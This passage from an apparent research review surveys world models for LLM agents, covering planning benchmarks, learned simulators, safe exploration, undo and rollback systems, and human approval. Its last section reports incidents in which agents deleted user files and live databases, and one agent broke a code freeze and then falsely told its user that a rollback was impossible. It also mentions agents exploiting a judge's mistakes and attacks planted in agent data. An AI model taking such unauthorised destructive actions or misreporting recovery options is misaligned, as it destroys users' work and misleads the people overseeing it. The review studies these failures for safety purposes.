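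Training makes this worse because each false success in simulation makes the agent more likely to repeat the command, and the agent discovers the problem only when it tries the command for real. A planning agent finds out sooner, since it sees a real reply after every real action. To catch such errors during training, MBPO keeps collecting real data with the updated policy and refitting the model. It also trains several models and picks one at random for each simulated step, so the agent can rarely exploit a mistake for long if only one model makes it.

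### Planning several steps ahead

WebDreamer, an early planner for web agents from *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), uses a language model to describe what would happen after each candidate action. The paper reports that WebDreamer did substantially better on three benchmarks than agents that don't look ahead. It was also competitive with tree search, which tries actions on the site itself, while being four to five times more efficient. Tree search has to undo each trial, which is often impossible on real websites. A 7B predictor trained on 3.1 million synthetic web interactions worked about as well as GPT-4o.

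In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses at each turn how many steps to look ahead, possibly none. For each step, the agent proposes an action and a separate model predicts the result, which becomes the starting point for the next step. The agent then looks for progress and problems in the imagined run and chooses a real action. The predictor is an 8B model fine-tuned on demonstrations and on the agent's own runs.

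In a trained version, the agent also learns how far to look ahead. For each step in the demonstrations, the researchers find the lookahead length that makes the agent most likely to take the teacher's action, with a penalty for each imagined step. The agent trains on these lengths, then practices in the real environment by reinforcement learning, with a similar penalty.

The table gives success rates for agents based on Qwen3-8B. The untrained agent without a model, ReAct, writes down some reasoning before each action.

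| Task | Untrained, no model | Untrained, with lookahead | Behavior cloning, no model | Trained with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 19.3% | 41.4% | 70.7% | 88.6% |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 8.6% | 19.9% | 49.7% | 57.0% |
| WebShop | 18.6% | 25.3% | 52.3% | 68.1% |

Much of the untrained agent's improvement on ALFWorld came from extra computation. It completed 36.4% of tasks when it used a similar amount of computation to generate and compare several candidate actions without predicting their results. The predictions therefore account for only 5 of the 22 percentage points gained, or seven of the 140 test tasks.

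It is unclear whether the model contributed to the trained agent's improvement. Without the reinforcement learning stage, the agent completed 71.4% of ALFWorld tasks, about the same as behavior cloning. On ScienceWorld, it completed 46.0% of familiar and unfamiliar tasks combined, compared with 53.6% for behavior cloning. Lookahead may have become useful once the agent had practiced with it, but the practice might have helped without lookahead. A fair test would include an agent with the same reinforcement learning but no model.

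The median decision took 14.2 seconds, including 7.8 seconds of imagining. Predictions became less accurate with each additional step. Success on ALFWorld was highest with three imagined steps, although a task there takes about eight steps.

### Hiding doubtful predictions

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEvolver, a planner that shows the agent only high-confidence predictions. The agent drafts an action, and a language model predicts how the environment will respond, using records of what similar actions did and rules written after earlier wrong predictions. If the model's confidence is above a threshold, the agent sees the prediction and can change its draft. Otherwise, the agent decides without it.

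The confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its prediction:

confidence = exp(average log probability per token)

This average can hide the token that matters most. Suppose a predicted reply has 100 tokens, and the model gives 99 of them a probability of 0.99. The last token, which names the object in a drawer, gets only 0.1, but the confidence is still 0.97.

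The table gives the share of tasks that ReAct agents solved at least once in five attempts.

| Planning method | ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-26B | ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 23.9% | 49.3% | 44.4% | 65.6% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, untrained version | 25.4% | 38.8% | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| WorldEvolver, all predictions shown | 24.6% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 62.2% |
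| WorldEvolver, only confident predictions shown | 26.1% | 50.7% | 52.2% | 63.3% |

Hiding doubtful predictions helped in all four columns, and again in four further tests with a different style of agent. The gains over having no learned model were smaller. Gemma solved three more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks and seven more of the 90 ScienceWorld tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved two more tasks on ALFWorld and two fewer on ScienceWorld, both well within chance variation. The researchers suggest that a stronger agent can already work out most of the information the predictions would provide.

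Imagine-then-Plan did worse than using no model in seven of the eight tests. In these experiments, the agent's own language model made the predictions without fine-tuning, and Gemma's predictions for this method matched only 1.5% of ALFWorld's replies exactly. When an agent plans several steps ahead with such a weak predictor, many errors can accumulate.

However, more accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to more completed tasks. Clearing WorldEvolver's memory before each run lowered its exact-match prediction accuracy on ScienceWorld from 51.6% to 20.7%. Clearing it before each task lowered the success rate by only about one point, although the memory still carried over between the five attempts at that task. Many wrong predictions don't change the agent's action, and when one does, the agent can often recover after seeing the environment's real response.

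WorldEvolver needs at least one prediction per turn and has the agent choose an action twice. If the second choice differs from the first, the system predicts again so that it can compare the new prediction with the real reply and learn from any mismatch.

### Agents with an exact simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether planners like these would do much better with perfect predictions. They gave agents an exact copy of the environment, where an agent could try any action and see its true result before acting. Nine models that can read images attempted four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles.

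Except for the GPT-5 family, the models did worse on average with the copy than without it. Across these tasks and a set of questions about images, some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the simulated results. Performance fell by up to 5% when simulation was optional or compulsory. Llama models used simulation most often but gained little, and larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones.

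An ordinary search program with the same copy of the environment could solve a small grid puzzle by trying moves systematically, so what the agents lacked was the ability to use the information. They often simulated the wrong thing, misread the result, or failed to act on it. Some features of the test may also have discouraged simulation. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulated step uses up one of the agent's limited steps, and simulated results go into the same history as real ones. The models also had no training with this tool.

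Training can help, but agents can learn to write convincing forecasts without learning to make accurate ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this in *Internalizing the Future* when they trained a 2B model on examples that contained lookahead. The model's forecasts were often wrong, and reinforcement learning didn't fix the problem. The team got better results by first training the model on many recorded runs, with summaries of later events inserted at earlier steps.

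The reinforcement learning stage also rewards the agent for stating its confidence accurately. If the agent gives its plan a probability q of success, it receives 1 − (1 − q)² when it succeeds and −q² when it fails. An agent that states 80% therefore receives 0.96 or −0.64. For any given chance of success, the average reward is highest when q equals that chance. On search and mathematics tasks, the full method beat other ways of training the same model.

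### Training on imagined web pages

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of branched rollouts to web agents. It started with NNetNav, an 8B agent already trained on recorded web sessions, and used a fine-tuned 120B model to simulate the websites. Since most clicks change only part of a page, the 120B model learned to describe the changes and apply them to the current page.

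Each imagined run begins at a random point in a recorded session and lasts up to five steps. At the end, a language model judges whether the agent has completed the task. The researchers replace half of the imagined runs with complete demonstrations from real websites and train the agent on the mixture by reinforcement learning. The agent doesn't visit any website during training.

They tested the agent on WebArena's copied websites and on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live sites. In the table, WebRL is an agent trained by reinforcement learning on its own runs in real web environments.

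| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, the starting agent | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| Lookahead with a world model at each turn | 22.4% | 25.6% |
| WebRL | 26.7% | 32.6% |
| DynaWeb with a predictor that had no web training | 20.9% | 28.6% |
| DynaWeb | 31.0% | 38.7% |

The WebVoyager result is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper gives a lower figure, 35.4%, in another comparison. Even that is 6.5 points above the starting agent. Without the predictor's web training, the imagined runs helped only somewhat on WebArena and not at all on live sites.

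Agents did best when imagined runs lasted four or five steps. Shorter runs often ended before the agent could complete anything, and longer ones accumulated errors. When only part of the page changed, the predictor described the change correctly 97% of the time. About 36% of actions led to a substantially different page, and 12% of those predictions were completely wrong, which is about 4% of all steps. If such errors are independent, about 20% of 5-step runs contain at least one, compared with 73% of 30-step runs.

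Training only on imagined runs made the agent worse than it was at the start. Replacing about 40% of those runs with real demonstrations improved it greatly, and further real data added little. The demonstrations came from the collection that NNetNav had already trained on, so they probably helped mainly by keeping the agent from learning behavior that works only in the model. The agent could also exploit the judge's mistakes, because the judge also sees only imagined pages.

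The experiments don't show how DynaWeb compares with running the same training on WebArena itself, which would be possible because researchers can reset its sites. WebRL used real environments, but its training method and data were different.

### Learning to predict before learning to act

An agent can also learn the dynamics without running a simulation, by training to predict the environment's replies before it trains on rewards. Ge, Fu and colleagues found that this helped in some tests and hurt in others. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* that the result depends on how the agent learns to predict.

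Xu and colleagues used a 7B model on ALFWorld. After reinforcement learning on the task alone, it completed 78.3% of tasks. When it first learned to reproduce the environment's replies word for word through supervised training, it completed only 60.8%. In another version, the model earned a reward if its prediction was close enough in meaning to the real reply, and it went on to complete 84.4%. They suspect that supervised training emphasized the wording of replies over what had changed, but they haven't tested this.

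The agent that first learned to predict replies through reinforcement learning also explored more. In about the same number of turns, it visited an average of 9.7 different states per task, compared with 8.1 for the agent trained only on the task. Training only on the task made the model worse at predicting replies, whereas learning to predict them first preserved most of that skill.

The two kinds of training also changed the network's weights in largely compatible ways. The researchers merged the weight changes from a model trained only to predict and a model trained only to act, without further training. The merged model completed 83.2% of tasks, almost as many as the model trained in sequence. So for this task, much of the benefit of learning the dynamics didn't depend on simulating anything during training or use.

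### Evaluating a new agent from old records

A company that has records of one agent may want to know how well another would do before letting it act. This problem is called off-policy evaluation. The classical method, importance sampling, gives each recorded run a weight:

weight = new agent's probability of the actions / old agent's probability of the actions

The transition probabilities cancel, so the method doesn't require knowing the dynamics. But the weights can become enormous over long runs. If the new agent is twice as likely to take each of 30 recorded actions, that run's weight is over a billion, and a few such runs largely determine the estimate.

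*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the new agent inside a model trained on the old agent's records. The model represents each observation as a list of numbers and generates the next list as a whole, starting from random noise and gradually removing it. An adapter converts the list into a form the agent can read. Other parts of the system predict the reward and whether the task is over. The estimate is the average reward over many simulated runs.

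To test the method, the researchers made five versions of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared the estimated ranking with the real one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The method's correlation averaged 0.82 across six tests, compared with 0.48 for the best classical method.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. An evaluator can rank most of these versions correctly just by detecting that random actions do harm. With only five versions, the estimates are also imprecise, and one 95% confidence interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00. A harder test with ten versions from two differently trained agents gave 0.81. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best agent succeeds 40% or 90% of the time, which a company would need to know before deploying it.

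The method steers predicted observations toward those in which the new agent's later actions are likely. This is questionable because a real environment's response doesn't depend on which agent will act next, so the steering could make an agent look better suited to the environment than it is. However, removing the steering lowered the correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30 in a test with only one random seed.

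### When a sandbox is the better choice

For code in a container or a copied website, running the environment in a sandbox usually works better than using a learned model. The sandbox returns the copy's actual responses, so prediction errors don't build up over long runs. It often needs less computation too. For example, a web server can return a page with far less computation than a 120B model needs to predict one. The learned model also requires real recordings before it can predict anything.

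Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues for using learned models where real actions are slow, expensive or risky. Reinforcement learning has worked best in games, mathematics and coding, where trying an action takes little time or money. But in machine learning engineering, a single action may start a training run that takes days. By the time the result arrives, other updates may have changed the agent so much that it can no longer learn reliably from its old action. A learned model could estimate the result immediately, and occasional real runs could correct its errors.

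A sandbox can also be wrong about the real environment. The simulation lemma applies to any imperfect copy, with ε measuring how often its replies differ from the live site's. A model trained on records from a live shop may be less accurate overall than a sandbox copy of the shop, but it can include out-of-stock items, which the sandbox may leave out.

Hidden state matters less for training than for planning. An agent can learn to shop by practising on invented products, if they are plausible and the site responds realistically. But to decide whether to place a particular order, it needs to know what the shop has in stock that day. For training, a reasonable approach is to use a sandbox where one exists and add short imagined runs, starting from real states, for situations it leaves out.

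## How can an agent explore when some actions cannot be undone?

When an environment's dynamics are unknown, an agent can learn what an action does by trying it, but if the action does permanent harm, trying it causes that harm. This problem doesn't arise when a model is writing text, because the effect of each token on the text is known in advance and the token can be deleted afterward.

Suppose an agent finds an undocumented command called `compact` on a company's server. The command might free disk space and speed up every later task, or it might delete the only copy of the customer records. Everything the agent has seen so far is consistent with both possibilities.

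Let q be the probability that the agent ever runs the command. The worlds look identical until it does, so q is the same in both. The agent therefore causes a disaster with probability q in the harmful world and misses a useful command with probability 1 − q in the harmless one. These probabilities add up to 1, so no learner can make both small. To do better, the agent needs another source of information, such as a manual, a copy of the server or a colleague who has run the command before. A backup would also help, by making the deletion reversible.

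### How many safe trials are enough?

Some actions do harm only occasionally. For example, a command may work on most days but corrupt a file if another program is writing to it. Safe trials then provide some evidence. If each trial independently causes harm with probability p, the chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

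After 100 safe trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 safe trials.

Collecting this evidence is itself dangerous. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 30,000 trials does permanent harm. If the action is ten times safer, the chance is still 26%. The bound also assumes that future uses resemble the trials. An agent that has safely issued 30,000 refunds of $20 has learned little about the risk of a $20,000 refund.

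### What the classical methods need to know

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only if it can probably get back to where it started. For example, a rover may drive into a crater if it estimates that it can probably climb out. It bases this estimate on a prior belief about the dynamics, which assigns a probability to each way the terrain might behave. If that prior underestimates how slippery the slope is, the rover can still get stuck.

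*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a second policy solely to return the agent to its starting state. Before each action, the agent estimates how well this reset policy would do afterward, and it turns back if the estimate is too low. The designers have to specify what counts as a good starting state. Getting stuck is part of how the agent learns which states are hard to leave, so someone occasionally has to reset it by hand.

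Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues instead penalize an agent for cutting off states it could have reached if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase, for instance, rules out every future state with an intact vase. Using this method requires a description of what would have happened without the agent, and enough knowledge of the dynamics to calculate which states remain reachable.

An agent can also estimate reversibility from experience. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, count how often an agent returns to a state within a fixed number of steps after taking an action there. If Φ is this estimated probability of return, the agent learns from an adjusted reward:

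adjusted reward = reward − λ(1 − Φ)

λ sets the size of the penalty. When an action turns out much worse than expected, the system also returns the agent to its previous state. In a small grid world with a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average reward by 55%.

Most of the improvement came from returning the agent to an earlier state, which works only if the environment allows it. The estimates of Φ also come from actions the agent has already tried. The method therefore suits a simulator, where a fall only lowers the score, much better than a live system.

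### Sorting actions in advance

Language agents start with more knowledge than the rover. They have read about deleting files and sending emails, and their developers can label tools before the agents use them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes.

| Class | What the agent can do afterward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing to undo, since the action changes nothing | Reading a file |
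| Reversible | Restore the earlier state exactly | Creating a file |
| Compensable | Make the result acceptable, at some cost | Booking a ticket that can be canceled for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing adequate | Settling a payment |

An agent can use the classes to handle users who change their minds in the middle of a task. The algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, compensates for what it can and makes a new plan. In 144 runs per method with DeepSeek-V3, this scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 for restarting and 2.78 for carrying on without undoing anything. It threw away an average of 0.78 completed actions, while restarting threw away 11.41.

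The tools in this test were simulated and correctly labeled, so the results show how much correct labels help but not how easy they are to produce. By definition, no algorithm can fully satisfy a new request that conflicts with an irreversible action already taken. Once a payment has settled, better planning can't resolve such a conflict, but moving the payment to the end of the task can help avoid it.

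Labels are harder to produce than the table suggests. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts it as irreversible, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Both can be right, because the class depends on the content of the message as well as on the tool. A correction repairs an email with the wrong meeting time, but not one with everybody's salaries attached.

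Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, with a separate one for actions that can be undone only with outside help or unlimited effort. An action counts as exactly restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen the changed version. They treat anything unrecognized as irreversible. Their draft registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers, and lists 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible.

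Sufi then reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were more severe than the registry's. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. Some labels were also wrong in particular situations. For example, the registry lists a commit in Git, a version-control system, as restorable, but in tests the documented undo command brought back the files and lost the record of a merge in progress.

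### Searching for an undo before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks each call individually. Experts write a catalog of which calls reverse or compensate for which others. Before the agent changes any data, the system searches the catalog for a sequence of calls that would undo the change, and blocks the action if it finds none. Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so a single irreversible step brings the score down to 0. Steps scoring 1, 0.99 and 0.81 give 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.80.

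The researchers tested six models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The check raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. With Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. With gpt-oss-120B on shop tasks, it fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and the system blocked 150 attempts to return delivered items. Customers often have a legitimate reason to return something, so an action that is hard to undo can still be the right one.

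Even the gains may have little to do with finding a way to undo actions. In a separate test on airline tasks, the full catalog raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.080, while a stripped-down version that blocked nearly every change raised it by 0.087. Presumably the agent was making many changes it shouldn't have, so almost any obstacle helped. The score also measures completed tasks, not prevented harm.

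### Resetting the conversation doesn't reset the world

Developers can always delete recent messages from an agent's context, but any changes the agent made to a database during those messages remain. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans up a database and writes a local report about its changes. Restoring the old report does not restore the database, so the two no longer match.

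In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Their system saves the agent's context and working files before every decision. When the agent thinks it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores both the context and the files to that point, then adds the note. The table gives GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 long engineering tasks.

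| What happens when the agent gets stuck | Success rate |
|---|---|
| It continues from where it is | 62.2% |
| The system restores files and context and keeps the note | 87.8% |
| The system restores context and keeps the note, but leaves the files | 43.9% |
| The system restores files and keeps the note, but leaves the context | 65.9% |
| The system restores files and context, but discards the note | 51.2% |

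Restoring only the context was worse than restoring nothing. It left the agent with files it had changed but no full record of the changes.

One task shows why full restoration helps. An agent repaired a software library, then ran a catalog generator with the wrong setting, which overwrote several deliberately damaged test files. Continuing after the mistake failed because the agent couldn't recreate those files exactly. Starting over recovered the test files but lost the repairs. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it ran the generator, kept the repairs and chose the right setting.

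After every submission to the benchmark, the agent receives a checker's description of the first requirement that its work doesn't meet. This gives the agent unusual help in noticing that it is stuck. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the tasks weren't designed around a list of requirements, the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, or about four more tasks. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. If the agent sent an email or made a payment after the saved point, rewinding removes the record from its context but doesn't undo the action.

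### Which notes to keep

The engineering results show that an agent needs notes from its failed attempt, but some of those notes stop being true when the environment is rolled back. Suppose an agent in a simulated laboratory finds a thermometer in the kitchen, picks it up and then ruins its sample. After a rollback to before it entered the kitchen, the note "there is a thermometer in the kitchen" is still true, but "I am holding the thermometer" is false, and an agent that believes it will plan the wrong next step. A note can also mislead by being too general, such as "heating the sample doesn't work" when heating failed only because the stove was off.

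Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, sort the notes to avoid both problems. Their system keeps the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure, including the conditions at the time. It leaves out the agent's current location and possessions, which the agent has to get from the restored state. The agent should recheck any observation that depended on an action the rollback has undone.

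The system also reviews the run from time to time, in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is stuck. On ScienceWorld, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, the full system completed 76.75% of tasks. The success rate was 70.48% with notes but no rollback, 69.37% with rollback but no notes, and 67.89% with neither. Each part adds little alone, and most of the gain comes from combining them. None of these comparisons tests rollback with unsorted notes, so they don't show how much the sorting contributes.

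Guo and colleagues' Planarian instead leaves the old conversation in place after a rollback and adds a description of the restored state and of what happened in the previous attempt. This preserves everything the agent learned, but the agent has to remember that the rollback undid some of the events it reads about.

### Undoing changes on other people's systems

Planarian can also reverse some changes outside the sandbox. All requests to a remote database go through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service. If the agent asks to delete some rows, the proxy does three things in a single transaction:

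1. It copies the rows that the command will affect.
2. It runs the command.
3. It records which rows changed.

The proxy rolls back by working through its records in reverse order, restoring deleted or altered rows and removing new ones. It then restores the local files and running programs. The proxy rejects any request that it can't make reversible.

In a replay of 50 database tasks, this added about 3% to the completion time. The increase is small because the system copies only what has changed and does much of the work while waiting for the language model. However, the prototype's proxy covers only SQL database commands. An email has no earlier version for the proxy to copy, so Planarian's rule wouldn't allow the agent to send one through the proxy.

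The method also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If someone is, an undo can do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a simulated colleague edit a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and asked for help when they were on the same line.

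Across 435 works on long-running agents, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found more attention to storing and retrieving an agent's state than to recovering it.

### Rehearsing in an emulator

An agent can rehearse an irreversible action in a simulation. In ToolEmu (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a language model simulates the tools, so developers can test an agent without building a copy of each service. When the agent tries to transfer money, for example, the model generates a plausible reply from the bank, and a second model evaluates whether the agent has done anything dangerous. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures ToolEmu found would also have occurred in reality. Even the safest agent failed in about 24% of the test cases.

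ToolEmu prompted a general model. Newer predictors that can serve as emulators, such as Qwen-AgentWorld, learn from recorded interactions. The one that Li, Inan and colleagues built can look up real records.

An emulator makes 30,000 trials affordable, but they test the emulator's behavior. Suppose its probabilities differ from the real environment's by at most ε in total variation. Then the probability of any outcome, including a disaster, can differ by up to ε:

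real failure rate ≤ failure rate in the emulator + ε

If 30,000 rehearsals put the emulated failure rate below 0.01% and ε is 2%, the real rate could still be as high as 2.01%. More rehearsals would barely lower this limit, but a better emulator would, and building one takes more data from the real environment or more knowledge of how it works. Emulation is therefore a good way to expose reckless agents but a poor way to prove that a careful one is safe. It is least reliable where the harm depends on facts missing from the emulator, such as who else is on a mailing list.

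### How average predictions hide permanent failures

A model's predictions can also leave out a danger that was in its training data. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies planners whose models represent each predicted state as a list of numbers. Developers usually train such a model to minimize squared error, and the average of the possible outcomes is the prediction that minimizes it.

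Suppose an agent crosses a frozen lake and falls through the ice with probability q. Call the far shore 1 and the hole 0. If the model predicts m, its average squared error is

(1 − q)(1 − m)² + q × m²

This is smallest when m = 1 − q. If the agent falls half the time, the model predicts that it will end up halfway between the shore and the hole, which never happens. As falls become rarer, the prediction approaches 1, the value for a safe crossing. If the agent falls 1% of the time, the model predicts 0.99.

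Chowdhury and colleagues instead sample eight possible futures for each plan and score the plan by its expected time to reach the goal. In their example, crossing takes 10 steps, but the agent falls through half the time and loses the whole 50-step episode. The expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps. A detour takes 20 steps, so the agent should take it.

The score also has to reflect that an agent can easily fall into the hole but cannot get out. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so it places an agent in the hole very close to one on the ice. The researchers instead train a one-way measure on recorded runs. Because no agent in those runs climbs out, the measure assigns a large distance from the hole to everywhere else, without anyone labeling the hole as dangerous.

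In a test with thin ice, planners that used one predicted future succeeded in at most 78% of episodes, while those that sampled several succeeded in at least 96.5%. The table gives the average over four tasks with permanent hazards.

| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.4% |
| One predicted future instead of eight | 70.1% |
| Ordinary distance instead of expected time | 63.4% |
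| No allowance for what the agent will see on the way | 88.9% |

The method did poorly at moving objects with a simulated robot. When the agent had to push a block around a pit, it succeeded 13.5% of the time. The original planner pushed the block straight across and succeeded 37.5% of the time. The safe route was longer than the planner could look ahead.

These hazards were also common, since a typical crossing failed about half the time. If the ice broke only 1% of the time, there would be a 92% chance that none of eight sampled futures included a fall. Even with perfect samples, the crossing would take 10.4 steps on average, so the planner would still choose the ice over the detour. That choice is sensible if a fall only wastes the rest of an episode, but if the fall stands for deleting a company's records, the score needs a much larger penalty than lost time.

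A language model that predicts replies as text gives each possible reply its own probability, so it doesn't average them in this way. But a planner that uses only the most likely reply still misses a failure that happens 1% of the time, because that failure is never the most likely result.

Agents can often remove the danger by looking first. In another of the paper's examples, two doors lead to the goal and one is locked. Guessing takes 14 steps on average, while first walking to a switch that shows which door is open takes 12 in total. Similarly, listing a folder's contents before deleting it takes one harmless command and may reveal that the folder holds the only copy of something. The command `compact` is harder to check because no harmless lookup reveals what it does.

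### Asking a person

The remaining option is for the agent to stop and ask before any action that can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often an agent would stop by replaying 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs contained attacks, in which text was planted in the agent's data to make it do something harmful. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the successful attacks.

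| When the system asks | Questions in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions it would ask about, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before actions that look severe | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before anything that writes data | 1,895 | 18 |
| By reversibility class, with a check for data leaks | 1,904 | 29 |

Sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of questions put to the user compared with asking before every write. The system would stop to ask the user before 22% of the agent's calls, and only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that succeeded would have finished without an interruption. It covered 11 more attacks than asking before every write, all because it treats fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data the agent has already read.

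No people took part in the replay, so it doesn't show how carefully a person would answer. If an action does permanent harm once in 500 uses and a person catches 95% of the harmful cases, the rate drops to 1 in 10,000. If the person approves everything out of habit, the rate stays at 1 in 500. The system also has to identify correctly what the person agreed to. One version of POLAR searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent, and its developers haven't validated how the search handles negation.

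Systems can ask the user fewer questions by delaying irreversible actions. For example, an agent can put 40 draft emails in an outbox for the user to check together before any are sent. Until then, the agent can delete a wrong email. This doesn't work if the agent needs a reply to one email before it can write the next.

Asking also helps only if the person knows something the agent doesn't. An administrator who has never seen `compact`, for example, would also have to decide whether to run it without knowing what it does.

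## What has gone wrong when agents misjudged their environment?

Telling an agent to ask before it does permanent damage doesn't help if the agent thinks the action is harmless. Agents have made this mistake in everyday use and in safety tests, and some of the people affected have published detailed accounts. In most of these incidents, the agent's wrong prediction was one of several causes.

### A folder that didn't exist

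In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent overwrote all but one of the files and couldn't recover them.

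Windows likely treated the missing folder's name as a new name for each file, so each file would have replaced the one moved before it, leaving only the last. The technical details are uncertain, though. A reader in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage pointed out that Gupta admitted having "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and writing the analysis with AI's help.

Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes the agent's explanation that creating the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later moves as successful. If so, no error message warned it, but listing the new folder before moving anything would have revealed the problem. Restrictions that limit the damage an agent can do can also stop it from checking its work, and that may have happened here, because the agent also wrote that its security settings kept it from searching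 outside the project folder.

### Two mistakes about one database

That same month, an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. Tom's Hardware reported that the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had imposed a code freeze, so the agent wasn't supposed to change anything.

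It is unclear what the agent expected its commands to do. When Lemkin questioned it, it wrote that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission. Obeying the freeze would have prevented the loss, whether or not the agent could predict what its commands would do. A separate development database would also have protected the live data, and Fortune (2025) reported that Replit introduced this separation afterward.

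The agent then made the opposite mistake and treated a reversible action as permanent. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. Replit's quick-start guide already stated that rollbacks include database changes, according to The Stack, so the agent could have learned this by reading the guide. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost.

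### The right command with the wrong file

In February 2026, an agent ran a command that destroyed the infrastructure of an online course platform. The command would have been reasonable a little earlier. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform and writes the newsletter alexeyondata, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages, and its `destroy` command removes everything on the list. The mistake developed in four steps:

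1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without the state file. Terraform therefore assumed that nothing existed and started creating duplicates of the infrastructure.
2. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Grigorev then copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform.
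4. The agent decided that `destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. It ran the command and deleted the platform, including two and a half years of students' work.

The agent understood `destroy` correctly but predicted the wrong result because the hidden state had changed. The agent itself had replaced the file, so it could have worked out the consequence from its own history. Terraform can also list what it is about to remove, but the agent ran the command with automatic approval. Fortune (2026) notes that some programmers let agents make more decisions alone to save time.

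Grigorev saw the agent's plan to use `destroy` and let the agent continue because the plan looked logical, so a request for approval would probably not have stopped it. The agent had also advised keeping the new project's infrastructure separate from the platform's, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The automated backups disappeared from Grigorev's account along with the database. Amazon's support staff found one that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

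### A deletion that reached the live system

Two months later, an agent made a similar mistake at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

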